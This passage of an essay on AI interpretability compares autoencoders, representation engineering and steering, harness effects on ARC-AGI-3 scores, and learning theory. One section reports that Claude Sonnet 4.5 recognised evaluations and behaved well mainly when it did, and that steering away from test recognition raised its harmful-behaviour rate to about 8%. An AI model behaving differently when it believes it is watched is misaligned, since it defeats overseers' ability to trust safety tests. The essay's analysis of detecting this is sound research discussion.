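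But the team hasn't abandoned autoencoders. In the same month, it released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a collection of autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models. In its technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say that they made it in response to a surge of work on circuits behind complex behaviour. The team also reports useful partial results, such as discovering that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

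In a more direct test of understanding, researchers deliberately trained a model to have a flaw, and other teams had to work out what was wrong with it. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The global-workspace experiments of 2026 are a further result that Hendrycks and Hiscott couldn't have considered. "Roughly nonexistent" is therefore too harsh, but the record gives little support to Amodei's hope that interpretability will reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

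### Steering with a direction

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, a method that Hendrycks helped to develop. Its units are patterns of activity across many neurons. In a simple version, researchers collect texts in which a model is honest and similar texts in which it isn't. They record the model's running state h at one layer and take the difference between the averages:

v = mean h (honest) − mean h (dishonest).

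The result, v, is a direction in the model's activity. Researchers can estimate how honest a new output is by measuring how far the model's state, h, lies in that direction. They can also steer the model by replacing h with h + αv while it runs, where α sets the strength of the change. A negative α steers the model away from honesty. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using representation engineering to make models more honest, remove dangerous knowledge and help them resist attacks.

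The contrast with mechanistic work is smaller than their essay suggests. An autoencoder's features are also patterns across many neurons. If a direction is a working part, it is a part of the model just as those features are, so it isn't at a higher mechanistic level. The approaches differ mainly in where researchers begin. In representation engineering, they choose a concept and look for a pattern that matches it, whereas with an autoencoder, they start from patterns and have to work out what these mean.

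This difference may explain the mixed results with autoencoders. *Position* (2025) argues that they work well for discovering unknown concepts but badly for acting on known ones. Smith and colleagues' autoencoder was poor at detecting harmful intent, but it drew their attention to a feature for question marks. They then noticed that only the harmless examples in their training material contained questions, a flaw they might otherwise have missed. Kantamneni and colleagues also found such flaws with simpler methods, so this advantage may be modest.

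Google DeepMind was most impressed by a case involving Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of harmful behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests had dropped to 0%. It had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for recognising tests. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Google DeepMind stresses that the researchers did this with a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening in the model.

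Steering shows that changing a model's activity in a certain way changes its behaviour. This lets us control the model without necessarily explaining how it works, just as someone can warm a room by turning up a thermostat without knowing that it contains a metal strip. To explain how the model recognises a test, we would also need to know what produces the pattern of activity, which later parts respond to it, and when this happens in ordinary use. Among the earlier tests for working parts, steering counts as a stimulation or inhibition experiment, and it can produce an effect by a route the model doesn't normally use.

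A direction may also combine several properties. Suppose a state has just two numbers, the first for honesty and the second for politeness. If the honest texts average (1, 0.5) and the dishonest ones (0, 0), then v is (1, 0.5), and steering with v makes the model more polite as well as more honest. If the model then admits its mistakes more often, we can't tell which change caused this.

Someone who only wants the model to admit its mistakes may not care what the intervention did. But the Sonnet researchers needed to know, because they wanted to learn how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The 8% figure could reflect the model's normal behaviour, or the subtraction could have caused some of the harm by disturbing something else. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Steering by the same amount in unrelated directions would be a useful check,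 because a similar rise would suggest that the disturbance caused the increase.

A 2026 essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that if researchers judge their work by such interventions, they will choose methods that improve a measurement over methods that produce understanding. Google DeepMind had already answered that a practical task can test understanding, as when researchers must uncover a goal that others have hidden in a model. This is a good reply where such a task exists.

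Researchers therefore have little reason to choose between the top-down and bottom-up approaches. Mechanistic explanation itself starts from the top, with a phenomenon to explain, and a successful steering experiment can show where to look for the mechanism. But researchers go wrong if they stop there and treat the steering direction as the explanation.

### One model, two harnesses

A top-down explanation of a model can include the larger system around it as well as broad patterns inside it. A model usually works within a system that includes a "harness", the software that gives it input, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. Research on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much the harness can matter. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

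In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The full results allow a fairer comparison than the two scores that attracted most attention, 62.7% and 99.9%, which differ in both the harness and how much reasoning the model could do.

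| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

We can't divide these scores into a share for the model and a share for the harness, because each part's contribution depends on the other. Changing the harness adds 35.9 points at maximum effort but 80.5 points at low effort. Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45.2 points with the Standard harness and 0.6 with the other harness. The score therefore isn't an aggregate by Wimsatt's conditions.

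An earlier investigation, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), suggests why. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had struggled with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew beyond 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra suggest the same thing.

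This is a mechanistic explanation in which the model is one of the parts, along with the stored reasoning, the record of moves and the game. The weights were the same with both harnesses, so nobody could explain the difference in scores from the weights alone. Researchers using representation engineering would face the same limit if they looked only at directions inside the model. OpenAI found the problem by examining how Sol played and what the harness let it see.

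The model still matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so most of the gap remains, and we would have to look at what changed between the models to explain it.

### How a network works and how it came to work that way

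Models differ because their makers trained them differently, so a full account of a model might seem to require its training history. Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Training guides a model's development as water and a trellis guide a plant's growth, without fixing the exact result.

But how a network works is a separate question from how training produced it. The hand-built copy of InceptionV1's curve circuit had a different history from the trained one but worked in much the same way. In Salmon's terms, we explain a circuit's present behaviour by the causes at work inside it, and its existence by the earlier causes that produced it.

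Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a theory of those earlier causes, which they call "learning mechanics". Here too, nothing is hidden. If θ stands for all the weights and L(θ) for the error, a simple training rule is

θ(next) = θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η sets the size of the step. Researchers can record every weight at every step, so Simon and colleagues say that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity.

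A network with two weights shows what a history can add. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and we train it to return the input unchanged, so ab should equal 1. With an input of 1, the error is (1/2)(ab − 1)². If the steps are very small, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab).

During training, a² and b² both grow at the rate 2ab(1 − ab), so a² − b² never changes. If a and b both start at 0.1, they stay equal and both end at 1. If a starts at about 1.94 and b at 0, they end at 2 and 0.5. Both trained networks give the right output for every input, and we can see how each one works from its weights. But only the starting point and the training rule explain why one network has the weights 2 and 0.5 when 1 and 1 would work equally well.

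Large networks are far harder to analyse, and the theory so far mostly describes overall quantities, such as how error falls as models get bigger. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. They expect researchers to need all three. They also liken the three to Marr's levels, so their scheme doesn't commit them to a single fundamental level of explanation, as Oppenheim and Putnam's does.

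Training could also explain why different networks sometimes develop similar mechanisms. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks with different designs and training data often learn similar representations, and that the similarity grows as models improve. If so, one explanation might cover many models. But they acknowledge that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

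A theory of training might even help us predict when a network will have separable parts. Researchers looking for mechanisms usually assume that features are directions in a network's activity, that they can locate features and circuits in particular components, that only a few matter for any one input, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. Simon and colleagues hope to derive these assumptions from the training process and the data, or to show where they fail. They still list a precise definition of "feature" as an open problem.
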